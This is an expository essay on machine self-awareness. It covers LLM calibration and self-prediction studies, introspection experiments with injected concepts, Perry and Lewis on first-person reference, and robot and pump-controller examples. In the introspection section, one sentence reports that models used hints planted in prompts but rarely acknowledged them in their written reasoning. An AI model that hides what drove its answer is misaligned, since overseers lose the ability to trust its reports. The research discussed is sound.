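A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word. It can answer questions on almost any subject, so nobody can list in advance what it knows. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, reported that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. For open questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. These estimates improved when the model first considered several of its other attempts. The researchers also trained models to estimate whether they knew an answer before proposing one. This ability carried over only partly to new tasks, where the estimates were less well calibrated.

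An estimate made in advance is especially useful for deciding whether to begin a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 programming problems, and separately had them attempt the problems. Every model overestimated how many it would solve. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the problems they would solve from those they would not. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

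Another experiment attached money to the decision. A model received nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task, and could accept or decline each one. It earned a dollar for a correct solution and lost a dollar for an incorrect one, so by the formula above it should have accepted whenever its chance of success was over 0.5. It could look back at its earlier contracts and their results. The researchers ran 512 such sequences, with tasks chosen so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting everything or declining everything would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per contract.

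GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour as it gained experience, and its profit stayed close to zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. It had not become better at picking out the tasks it could do, but its estimates fell somewhat and it became much more reluctant to take a risk. Every model kept predicting a success rate above 50 per cent, even though it had failed about half the tasks in its record.

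Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models acted on their estimates. Each model quite consistently accepted contracts when its estimate was above some threshold and declined them otherwise. These decisions were approximately rational given the estimates, but they were not the best available because the estimates were too high, like that of the program that estimates 0.8 when the true value is 0.6.

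The contracts required little knowledge specific to one model. For most of the models, the researchers drew the tasks from 271 problems that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that none had solved. A model could have sorted these by knowing which problems are hard for language models in general.

In the last experiment, ten models worked on faults in real software, taking up to 70 steps on each and estimating their chance of success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model at the task, became substantially less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve. Models that reason at length before acting were no better at predicting their success than the others. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for later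 ones. But the more capable models tested did not reliably make better estimates, so one cannot assume that later models do.

### Whether models have special access to themselves

A model could estimate its success from general knowledge about language models, or it could somehow consult its own internal state. Philosophers use the term privileged access for a way of knowing one's own mind that other people do not have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of a person who knows whether she is hungry without observing her own behaviour.

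Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models for privileged access. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, which makes one sentence grammatical and the other not. They measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences, and also asked the model which sentence was better. If a model answers by consulting its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match another model's.

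But similar models also have similar probabilities, so a model's answers could match its own probabilities well without privileged access to them. The researchers therefore controlled for similarity, and included nearly identical models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They found no sign of privileged access. The models judged grammar well by either method, but their answers matched their own probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of the nearly identical models. Even within a single model, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25. A test with word prediction gave the same result.

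*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also describes an experiment with the opposite result. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. Song and colleagues reply that this comparison did not control for similarity between the models, and that the effect required special training. Their own null result leaves open whether larger, closed models would do better.

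Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less. They compare weaker definitions to a case in which somebody takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can then correctly report that he has a fever, but he has learned it in the same way as anyone else in the room.

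Their experiment concerned another kind of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Four models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the actual setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than another model's. This is good evidence that such reports are not introspective, but temperature is a hard test because the setting normally takes effect after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network may contain no trace of it.

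*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether a Claude model could detect a change made inside its own network. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded the pattern of internal activity that a word such as "bread" produces in the model, and subtracted the average pattern for other words. He then added the result to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an "injected thought" and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word, and then named the concept correctly. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, and injections did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions.

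Lindsey requires an introspective report to meet four conditions. It must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, that dependence must be internal rather than through the model's own written output, and the model must internally represent the state as its own. He concedes that he did not demonstrate the last condition directly. He also stresses that the model usually failed. When he asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection.

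Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with two large open models, Qwen and Llama, and 821 concepts. At the best injection point, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its usable responses and Llama in 31.7 per cent, again with no false alarms. But neither model named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any injection point. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". If the models had partial access to the concept, one would expect their wrong guesses to resemble it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but cannot reliably identify what it was.

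Their controls give some reason for caution even about this. With injections at some points in the network, the models reported injections into *another* model as often as into themselves, which suggests that the injection only made them more likely to say yes to such questions. At one of the better settings, Qwen claimed 29 per cent of the time to feel as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so some effect remained, but part of the raw detection rate may come from the same bias towards saying yes.

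Training can make detection far more reliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which a little extra training raised detection to up to 95.5 per cent and correct naming to 71.2 per cent, with no false alarms, on concepts that had not appeared in the training. This shows that a designer can build a detector for one kind of internal disturbance into a model, but not that the model can report why it chose an answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that when researchers planted hints in a prompt, models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

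### Self-knowledge or a property of the output

Suppose a program is right 80 per cent of the time when it gives an answer with 80 per cent confidence. Does it know something about itself?

There is a good case that a calibrated program need not be self-aware. Calibration describes how well scores match results over a long series, and a program can achieve it without examining itself. The program that stated 70 per cent for every question was perfectly calibrated, but its designer could have set that number in advance. An outsider with a record of the program's past answers could often produce the same score. Song and colleagues argue in their paper on temperature that such a report is no different in practice from an external evaluator's verdict. A program that only displays its score also makes no use of it, like the golf cart whose needle only the driver reads.

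The case for saying yes is that the score concerns this program's own chance of being right, which can differ from another program's chance on the same question. If one model has learned much more Hungarian than another, accurate scores for a question about Hungarian grammar would have to differ between them. A program that also uses the score to decide whether to answer is acting on information about itself, as the models did when they accepted or declined contracts. The source of the information seems irrelevant. A man who learns from his wife that he snores, and books a separate room when he travels with a colleague, is acting on knowledge about himself, even though she was better placed to obtain it.

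The second argument is stronger if self-awareness means having and using information about oneself. By that standard, a score becomes part of a self-model once it helps determine whether the program answers. But using the score this way is not introspection, and good calibration is not evidence that the program has privileged access to anything.

For an engineer, the source of the score matters mainly when the outside alternative requires a lot of computation or is out of date. Having a second model check every answer adds computation each time. A table of past success rates is quick to consult, but if the developers retrain the program, the table may be wrong until they test it again. A score that depended on the program's current internal state could change with retraining.

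## Programs that refer to themselves

The man who snores can act on what his wife tells him only if he realises that it is about him. This step is usually too easy to notice, but the philosopher John Perry once failed to take it. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack and tell him that he was making a mess. Perry pushed his cart around a tall counter, and the trail became thicker with each lap, but he couldn't catch up with anyone. Finally he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, and he stopped to rearrange it.

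### What the shopper learned

Perry believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He was that shopper, so his belief was true and about himself, but it only kept him walking. He later learned something he would express by saying "I am making a mess", and it is hard to say exactly what this adds to his earlier belief.

The word "I" is not short for a name or a description. If Perry had learned that John Perry was making a mess, he would have stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which contains "I" again. A description has the same problem, even a detailed one. If he had learned that the culprit was the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, he might have started looking for a man with a beard. The description could also be wrong. If he had shaved and forgotten, no bearded philosopher would have been making a mess,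 but "I am making a mess" would still have been true.

Pointing at the right person doesn't help either. Perry imagines mirrors at the ends of the counter, in which he sees a shopper with a torn sack and doesn't recognise himself. He points and says, truly, "He is making a mess," then walks faster to catch up with the shopper.

Perry concludes that we must distinguish what a person believes from the state the person is in when believing it. All shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same kind of state, which leads each of them to check their own cart, but each has a belief about a different person. Another customer can believe of Perry that he is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in that state. Perry gained first-person reference, which means representing something as true of oneself and not merely of an object that happens to be oneself.

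Time raises the same problem. In another of Perry's examples, a professor knows that a meeting starts at noon, and at noon he is still sitting in his office. He gets up only when he realises that it starts now.

### Two gods and two robots

*Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis, 1979) describes two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one found out, he would know more than before, even though he had no facts about the world left to learn. Lewis says that the god on the tallest mountain, for example, would ascribe to himself the property of living there.

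Lewis analyses all belief this way. Even believing that a certain glue dissolves in acetone means ascribing to oneself the property of living in a world where it does. Perry holds that people believe ordinary facts and that the difference lies in the believer's state. On both accounts, adding more facts to a machine's database will not enable it to identify which entries are about itself.

Lewis asserts without argument that the gods' predicament is possible, and one may doubt whether a god could throw thunderbolts without noticing that he was the one throwing them. But an engineer could easily build something similar. She could copy one complete database, with the position and serial number of every machine, into two identical warehouse robots and leave out any record of which robot each copy is in. Each robot could then answer any question about either serial number except which one was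 its own.

Lewis also discusses an easier case, taken from Perry. Rudolf Lingens, who has lost his memory, is lost in the Stanford library, where he reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the building. He can't learn who or where he is from reading alone, but he can also look around. If the books convince him that only one person in the world has the view he now has, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens on the sixth floor, he can conclude that he is Lingens and that he is on the sixth floor. He can do this because his view of the shelves is already information about himself.

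### What makes a symbol stand for the robot itself

Suppose ten robots share a warehouse, and a central computer broadcasts the message "robot 7 has a low battery". Robot 7 receives the message, but its program has no record that it is robot 7. It stores the message as it would one about robot 3 and keeps stacking boxes. If it has a rule for helping stranded robots, it may go looking for robot 7.

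Adding the sentence "I am robot 7" to the robot's memory may not work, as Anderson and Perlis (2005) show in *The roots of self-awareness*. They imagine a robot called JP-B4 that is leaking oil. Under its rules, a robot leaking oil needs repair, and a robot needing repair must get to the repair shop. Its routine for getting a robot there is to find the robot, grab it and tow it. If JP-B4 stores the sentence "I am leaking oil", it will try to find, grab and tow something called "I", and will probably report that it cannot find it.

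Anderson and Perlis then change the routine so that the robot drives to the shop if the name is "JP-B4". For any other name, it still finds, grabs and tows. Now "JP-B4 is leaking oil" gets the robot to the shop, but "I am leaking oil" still does not. They also add a language program that replaces "JP-B4" with "I" whenever the robot speaks. The robot then uses "I" perfectly in conversation, but the symbol that sends it to the shop is still "JP-B4".

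They conclude that a symbol represents a robot to itself because of its role in moving the robot to act. Their definition has three conditions:

1. The robot uses the symbol to represent something.
2. The symbol represents that robot.
3. Whenever the robot sets out to act on whatever the symbol stands for, it in fact acts on itself.

"The only bearded philosopher in the market" meets the first two conditions for Perry but not the third, because trying to stop that philosopher would not make Perry himself stop. The symbol "robot 7" has the same defect in the warehouse. It represents the robot that received the message, but an instruction to take robot 7 to the charger sends that robot on a search. The designer can fix this by making the charging routine treat "robot 7" as a special case, as JP-B4's repair routine did. The message still describes the same robot and the same battery, but it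 now sends the robot to the charger.

The third condition is strict because it covers every action. A robot whose charging routine treats "robot 7" as itself, but whose repair routine does not, would fail the condition even though it would still get to the charger. It seems more useful to say that a symbol can represent a robot to itself for some purposes and not for others. An engineer would then have to check each routine separately.

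Words such as "I" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them and when, are called indexicals. "JP-B4" is not one, because it refers to the same robot whoever uses it. Here Anderson and Perlis follow the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who argued in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) that acting on a thing does not generally require taking account of the relation between an indexical and what it refers to. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) replies that he never claimed belief requires a mental version of "I" or "now". He meant that these words can be essential for conveying information. If a woman rushes out of her office saying that her meeting starts now, her office-mate understands why she is leaving. He would not have understood if she had said that it starts at noon. On this reading, Perry's claim is compatible with a robot that gets itself repaired without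 an inner "I".

### How a robot can tell which information is its own

A robot also has to file information under the right symbol. This is easy for some sensors. A battery gauge or joint-angle sensor can only measure the robot it is built into, so the designer can have all its readings filed under that robot's own symbol, and the robot doesn't have to work out which robot they describe.

Recognizing itself through a camera is harder for a robot, because the camera shows many objects. Anderson and Perlis suggest measuring all positions from the robot, so that whichever object contains the zero point is the robot itself. This works only if the robot knows where its camera is relative to its body, and the camera may not show all of its body. The joint sensors can also help. If the camera shows oil leaking from an arm exactly where the joint sensors locate the robot's own elbow, the robot can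 record the leak under its own symbol.

Sorting matters most when robots share information. Anderson and Perlis imagine a rescue team of robots, each with direct access to what the others perceive and believe. A train is rushing towards one robot, while another has to keep still to avoid a tiger. If the team pools these beliefs without recording whose they are, the first robot may keep still in front of the train.

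*Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness* (Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated robot, Cogito, that can solve a version of Perry's mirror problem. Cogito has a rule that if another agent twice performs the same action as Cogito at the same moment, that agent is its reflection. Cogito waves left and then right, and the figure in front of it does the same. The figure has a red splotch on its head, so Cogito infers that it has one too and wipes it off. Robot 7 could find out its number in a similar way, by driving forward a metre and checking the warehouse map to see which robot had moved. Both methods require the robot to register its movements as its own from the start, just as Lingens needed his own view of the library.

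### Programs that print themselves

A program can refer to itself perfectly and gain nothing from it. The clearest example is a program that prints its own complete text without reading the file that stores it. Programmers call it a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine.

Writing one seems impossible at first. A command to print some text must contain that text plus the word "print", so it is always longer than what it prints. The solution is to use the same text twice, once as an instruction and once as material for the instruction to work on. This can be done in English:

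> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will write out the whole of it, including the part in quotation marks. In the programming language Python, two lines are enough:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name s. The second inserts the template into itself and prints the result, which is the same two lines. In the template, %r marks where the inserted text goes and puts quotation marks around it, \n starts a new line, and %% prints as a single %.

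The stored template is information about the program, and the program uses it. But a self-model has to help a system choose what to do or say, and this program makes no choices because it prints the same text every time. It would print that text even if it were full of security flaws. It also cannot direct any action at itself, so nothing in it plays the role that "JP-B4" plays in the robot.

A program can benefit from access to its own text if it uses what it finds there. For example, it could compare its text with a trusted copy and stop running if the two differed. McCarthy thought programs that examine themselves would probably need a feature of Lisp that lets a program handle other programs, or itself, as data with a visible structure. He noted that programmers had hardly used this feature and that newer languages had dropped it, which he considered a mistake.

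### A robot that reports its own actions

CASSIE, the robot Shapiro described at the 2004 workshop, has a symbol for itself and uses it in all its beliefs about itself. The program has two levels, which Shapiro calls mind and body. Most beliefs reach the mind through conversation or the senses, but the body enters beliefs about CASSIE's actions directly as it carries them out. CASSIE therefore does not have to observe a robot moving and work out which robot it is.

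The body level also keeps three registers, small stores that each hold one symbol. The register called I holds CASSIE's symbol for itself, YOU holds the symbol for whomever it is talking to, and NOW holds the symbol for the present time. When CASSIE starts an action, the program puts a new time in NOW and records that it comes after the old one. This series of times lets CASSIE remember events in order and use the right tense.

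Shapiro prints a conversation in which he tells CASSIE that John went to the green robot, then sends CASSIE to the green robot and on to a man called Bill. When he asks CASSIE where it is, it replies that it was near him, was near the green robot and is near Bill. Bill later asks who went to the green robot, and CASSIE names both John and itself. CASSIE had learned of John's trip from Shapiro and of its own from its body level, but it stored both in the same form, so one question could retrieve both.

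This single transcript doesn't show how often CASSIE made mistakes. But the design is close to what Anderson and Perlis recommended a year later, with information about the robot's own actions going directly to its symbol for itself. One version of CASSIE could also hear itself talking. Shapiro used this to coordinate its actions with its speech, so that its reasoning didn't get ahead of what it was saying.

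### The robots and the dumbing pills

In 2015, three small humanoid robots took a test that depended on a robot hearing its own voice. In the wise-men puzzle, people have to work out something about themselves, such as whether there is mud on their forehead, from what the others say. The robots' test came from a variant by Floridi (2005), in *Consciousness, Agents and the Knowledge Game*, where the decisive clue is the player's own answer. A prisoner takes one of five tablets, two of which make whoever takes them unable to speak, and has to say which kind he took. He says he can't tell, then hears himself speaking and realises that he must have taken a harmless one.

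Floridi argued that a player can win only by recognising that he himself is the one speaking, and that winners must therefore be self-conscious. Selmer Bringsjord, an AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, took this as a challenge. He argued in *Meeting Floridi's challenge to artificial intelligence from the knowledge-game test for self-consciousness* (2010) that AI based on logic could pass the test in the foreseeable future. Five years later, he and his colleagues tried it with three Nao robots:

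1. They connected the robots to a program that searches for logical proofs.
2. They tapped each robot on the head in place of giving it a pill, and muted two of the robots without informing them.
3. A tester asked, "Which pill did you receive?" Each robot tried to prove that it had not received a dumbing pill.
4. All three failed and tried to say "I don't know". Only the third made a sound. It heard itself, added this fact to its memory and tried the proof again.
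5. This time it succeeded, and it announced, "Sorry, I know now!"

Once the robot knows that it spoke, it can easily prove that it did not take a dumbing pill, because a robot that has taken one cannot speak afterwards. The difficulty is in knowing that it was the one who spoke, because a microphone records only that somebody did. In an earlier computer simulation of the test, the program gave the robot the fact that it had itself said "I don't know". Bringsjord and colleagues explain that this stands in for a complex process of perception, which they did not model. They do not explain how the real robot recognised the voice as its own.

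This matters because the muted robots had microphones too. If one of them had mistaken the third robot's voice for its own, it would have wrongly concluded that it could speak, and nobody would have heard the mistake because the robot was mute. The correct announcement therefore does not show that the robots could tell their own voices from others'. A better test would display each robot's conclusion on a screen and include trials in which a muted robot hears another one speak.

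The Christian Science Monitor covered the experiment under the headline *Experimental robot shows signs of self-awareness*. Bringsjord does not believe the robots are self-conscious, because he thinks true self-consciousness requires conscious experience, which he believes no machine can have. He claims only to have built machines that pass a test and have some of the logical structure of self-consciousness.

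*Did three Nao robots pass a test for artificial consciousness?* (2015), from the REINS research project at Utrecht University, called the press claims a gross exaggeration. It pointed out that the robots needed only some well-known patterns of reasoning and the ability to remember what they had said. It argued that self-observation is probably necessary for self-consciousness but not sufficient, and that remembering one's own words is not a very relevant kind of self-observation. This is a fair objection to the press claims, though it slightly understates what the test requires. The robot also has to know whether its attempt to speak succeeded, because a muted robot that remembered trying to speak and took this as proof that it had spoken would get the wrong answer.

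Floridi dismissed pre-programmed answers to an earlier version of his game as a "brittle trick", and the same complaint may apply to the robots. He mentions that the game would work equally well with tablets that paralyse the arms, if the players answered by raising a hand. The robots would provide stronger evidence if they could pass that version without changes to their programs.

### A world with only one agent

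All these machines have to distinguish themselves from others, but a robot that works alone may not need a symbol for itself. McCarthy noted in 2004 that one can write that "hungry" holds in a situation without stating who is hungry, provided that the sentence belongs to an inner context in which everything is about the agent itself. People do the same when they write "Tired, slept badly" in a diary. McCarthy would write Hungry(I) only if the agent had to compare its hunger with that of other agents.

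Perry's recent paper supports this. When he sees a waiter put a beer in front of him, he learns a fact about himself, that he has a beer within reach, and he picks it up and drinks it. He needs no inner word for himself, because his eyes show him what is in front of him and his arm moves only his own hand. Similarly, a robot can have a rule that sends it to its charger when "battery low" is true. The rule cannot send the wrong robot, because the robot's gauge measures only its own battery and its motors move only that robot.

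However, being alone is not quite enough. Perry could have followed his own trail of sugar around an empty supermarket, believing that an earlier customer had left it. A lone robot could likewise mistake its own oil on the floor for another robot's. If its designer knows that no other robot has ever been there, she can again write a rule without a subject, such as "if there is oil on the floor, go for repair". Otherwise the robot needs some way to record whether the oil is its own. A robot may also need to connect itself with a name or description that people use for it, for instance when engineers send a distant rover a correction to its position.

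Even in a group, a central computer can do some of this work. When "battery low" arrives over robot 7's radio channel, the computer can add the name and record that robot 7 has a low battery. It can also remove the name and send "battery low" to robot 7 alone, so the robot doesn't need to know its number. But if robot 7 receives the charge levels of all ten robots and has to decide whether to take the longest job, it must know which level is its own.

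## What the simplest self-aware system could be

On his last slide, McCarthy asked what the simplest self-aware system is. The answer is different for each meaning of "self-aware". Four standards cover most of the disagreement: using any fact about one's own state, having a belief about how reliable one's own readings are, referring to oneself in the first person, and having the explicit self-awareness that Amir and colleagues wanted.

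### Four standards and their simplest instances

The roboticist Alan Winfield proposes the lowest standard in his Robohub article. He suggests that a system is minimally self-aware if it can monitor some internal property and react appropriately when that property changes. A robot that only measures its battery would fail, but one that also switches on a warning light would pass. A household smoke alarm that chirps when its battery is low is just as simple. It needs only a voltage measurement, a threshold and a buzzer.

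The smoke alarm cannot represent that its measurement might be wrong. A device that meets the second standard needs at least one more bit to record whether its reading is reliable, and some way to change that bit. The tyre-pressure warning in many cars works roughly like this. The lamp lights steadily if a tyre is soft, but flashes before staying lit if the warning system has failed.

A stored number can be enough for first-person reference. Suppose a hotel has forty wireless light bulbs on one radio channel. Each bulb receives every command but carries it out only if the number in the command matches the number in its own memory. In bulb 17, the symbol "17" therefore plays the role that Anderson and Perlis described, at least for switching on and off, because a command about "17" makes the bulb act on itself. The bulb meets the third standard but not the first two, because it has no gauge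 and no record of its own reliability.

No household system meets the workshop's standard, which is a full self-model available to general reasoning and communication. Amir and colleagues add that a system may show self-awareness in how it organises its simpler abilities, for example by choosing what to monitor. Their definition doesn't require knowledge of many subjects, so the simplest system that meets it could know about little more than itself and one small job.

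### A pump controller

A small controller can combine the first three standards. Imagine a farm where several battery-powered pumps fill drinking troughs. The gauge on each battery broadcasts the pump's name and its charge, as a percentage, on a radio channel that all the controllers share. Each controller has a wire to one motor. An hour of pumping uses about 5 points of charge. The controller on pump 3 runs this program:

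```
me = "pump 3"
trusted = yes
old = reading(me)
turn motor on

every hour:
    new = reading(me)
    if motor is on and new >= old:
        trusted = no
    if trusted = no:
        turn motor off
        send(me, "inspect the gauge")
    else if new < 20:
        turn motor off
        send(me, "charge the battery")
    else:
        turn motor on
    old = new
```

The command *reading(me)* fetches the latest charge that any gauge has broadcast under the name "pump 3". If the motor has been running and the charge has not fallen, something is wrong with the gauge, so the controller ignores its readings, turns off the motor and requests an inspection. After replacing the gauge, an engineer restarts the program.

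Without the battery reading, the controller would run the motor until the battery was flat. A timer could stop the motor after sixteen hours, when a full battery would be down to 20 per cent, but this would work only if the pump always started with a full battery.

Without *trusted* and the test that changes it, the controller would rely on every reading the gauge broadcast. If the gauge stuck at 60, the motor would run for about twelve more hours, until the battery was empty. If the same battery powered the radio, the pump could not report the problem.

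The stored bit lets the controller keep the motor off once the test no longer applies. Without it, the controller would turn off the motor when the charge reading had not fallen. An hour later, the test would not apply because the motor was off, so the controller would respond to the reading of 60 by pumping again. The motor would run every other hour until the battery was flat.

Without *me*, the controller could not choose among the readings on the channel. It might run its motor because pump 5's battery was full. If pump 5 was idle, its charge would not fall, and the controller would call for someone to inspect a working gauge, without naming a pump. The controller would not need *me* if each gauge had its own wire and the farm's computer could tell which radio was calling.

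Without the call for inspection, the pump would still stop safely, but the trough could run dry before anybody noticed. In *Self-aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bellman, Landauer and colleagues discuss a more serious device of about this size, the insulin pump. They consider it most important that such medical devices recognise when they must ask for help.

The controller's self-knowledge is still crude. If the gauge reads 30 points too high but falls at the normal rate, the test will not detect the fault. If somebody swaps in a fresh battery while the motor is running, the charge will rise and the controller will stop a working pump. Bellman and colleagues recommend that any evaluation of self-awareness include its drawbacks. Here the self-check takes very little computation, but a false alarm on a hot day could leave the animals without water.

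The controller is also far from meeting the fourth standard. Suppose the charge is 60 and the farmer asks whether the pump can run for ten hours tonight. Ten hours would take the charge down to 10, below the limit of 20, so the answer is no, although the pump could run for eight. The program contains this limit only as part of a rule for stopping the motor, so it cannot use the limit to answer her. It would need to store its limits, abilities, goals and history as statements that a general reasoning program could combine, and have some way to converse.

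It would also need to represent what others know about its knowledge. For example, if the farmer acknowledges the call for inspection, the pump controller could record that she knows it has detected the fault, and stop calling her every hour.

An engineer could probably build such a pump with a vocabulary of a few dozen words. The hard part would be making its reasoning general. A program with prepared answers to twenty questions might look the same in a demonstration, but it would fail when the farmer asked something its designer had not expected. The simplest system that meets the workshop's standard can therefore have little knowledge, but it must be able to use that knowledge much more flexibly than the controller can.

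### The engineers' scales

Engineers have proposed scales that include much simpler systems. Lewis, Chandra and colleagues (2015), in *Architectural Aspects of Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Computing Systems*, adapted five levels from the psychologist Ulric Neisser's account of human self-knowledge. (Their lead author is the computer scientist Peter Lewis, not the philosopher David Lewis, who imagined the two gods.) The pump controller has some of the levels:

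| Level | What the system can obtain knowledge of | The pump controller |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus awareness | What is acting on it now, so that it can respond | Has it: it reads its charge |
| Interaction awareness | How its actions and its surroundings affect each other | Lacks it: the designer supplied the fact that pumping drains the battery |
| Time awareness | Past events and likely future ones | Has a little: it remembers one earlier reading |
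| Goal awareness | Its current goals, preferences and constraints | Lacks it: it cannot examine or change its limit of 20 |
| Meta-self-awareness | Its own levels of awareness and how it is using them | Has a little: it can discover that its gauge has failed |

A later book, *Self-aware Computing Systems* (Lewis, Platzner and colleagues, 2016), explains that the levels are not a hierarchy, although stimulus awareness is the most basic and meta-self-awareness is typically the most complex. The pump, for example, has a trace of meta-self-awareness, in a single bit, but lacks two of the levels in between.

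The other scale comes from the computer scientist Samuel Kounev. Jantsch (2017), in *Self-Awareness in Systems on Chip*, quotes his definition of 2011, which requires three properties. One can illustrate them with an online shop that has promised to load every page within a second:

1. It is *self-reflective* if it knows what software and hardware it runs on, what it has promised, and when any of this changes.
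2. It is *self-predictive* if it can estimate what will happen to its loading times if the number of visitors doubles, or if it adds a server.
3. It is *self-adaptive* if it adds the server before the Saturday rush, so that it keeps its promise without paying for more servers than it needs.

These properties build on each other. Jantsch explains that a system can predict once its self-model covers how it changes as well as its present state, and that prediction lets it act early. In 2015, Kounev and colleagues revised the definition to require that a self-aware system keep learning models of itself and its environment, and reason with them to pursue goals that might change. The pump controller does not meet this definition because it learns only one bit and does not reason.

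Amir and colleagues excluded many systems that qualify at the lowest level of each scale. Stimulus awareness requires only that a system respond to what is currently acting on it. Lewis and colleagues call awareness of outside stimuli public self-awareness, so a thermostat qualifies although it measures only the room. Kounev's first property is more demanding, but the online shop could have it without general reasoning or the ability to converse. In the workshop's terms, the shop would only be monitoring itself.

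The difference is mostly one of purpose. The workshop was meant to direct research towards abilities that no machine had, so its participants set aside battery monitors and similar systems at the start. Lewis and colleagues wanted a common vocabulary for engineers deciding how much self-awareness to build into a product, and expected one or two levels to be enough for some products.

### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

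*Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness* (2025) notes that the academic community has not yet provided a specific definition of self-awareness. But most recent proposals for artificial agents are close to one of the four standards.

*Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) sets a threshold close to the lowest. It defines awareness as the ability to process, store and use information for goal-directed action, including information about the system itself. It proposes giving each system a profile rather than a single score, so a machine could rate highly on one dimension and poorly on another. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) makes "state awareness" one of three minimum conditions for being an agent, and requires that awareness to persist between interactions. The pump controller meets this condition because it remembers its last reading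 and whether to trust its gauge, but a language model that handles each request with no memory of earlier ones does not.

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition of introspection, under which a language model can qualify by correctly inferring its own temperature setting from a sentence it has just written. The model uses information about itself to choose what to say, so it meets the lowest standard. Song and colleagues reject such definitions because anyone else could make the same inference from the same sentence.

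*Autoreflection* (2026) describes a standard close to the second one. A system that meets it compares measurements of its own operation with its expectations and draws conclusions, as the pump does when its charge fails to fall. The system must also be able to describe parts of its own design, policies or limitations, but the pump's only description of itself is a prepared message about its gauge.

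Several proposals concern the boundary between a system and everything else. *Marti-5* (2025), which describes a program that plays Atari video games, treats the ability to draw this boundary as necessary but not sufficient for any higher self-awareness. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) requires an agent to be aware of itself "as myself" (first-person reference), to introspect, and to be able to reflect on itself and change.

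*AwarenessBench* (2026) tests a language model for a "minimal self" by checking whether it represents itself as software with no body. For example, a model fails if it answers questions about personal experiences as though it were human. The result is useful, but passing doesn't establish first-person reference. A model could pass by knowing what is true of language models in general, just as a warehouse robot could know that robots have wheels without knowing which robot it was. The test also tells the model that "you" refers to the model itself, whereas a test of first-person reference would have to check whether the model makes that connection unaided.

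The most demanding proposal is *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026). It requires an agent to identify which running program it is, keep a continuous record of itself, represent its goals and state, estimate its abilities and limits, distinguish knowledge from assumption, and model its relationships with its owner and other agents. These requirements are nearly the same as the workshop's 2004 list. The paper does not require that a general reasoning system be able to use all this knowledge, though it calls for reasoning about how the agent develops.

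### Whether the lowest standard admits everything

If a smoke alarm is self-aware, the term may seem worthless. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) does not even count a thermostat as an agent, because a thermostat compares the temperature with a setting but does not assess whether the difference matters. One could say the same of a smoke alarm checking its battery.

Even the lowest standard excludes a thermostat that measures only the room and a golf cart whose battery gauge just moves a needle. A fuse is a harder case because it responds to its own temperature by melting. But the melting is both the detection and the response, so the fuse has no separate reading that could serve another purpose. By contrast, an engineer could connect the smoke alarm's voltage reading to a light or a radio instead of a buzzer. It is reasonable to count the alarm and exclude the fuse, though the difference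 is small.

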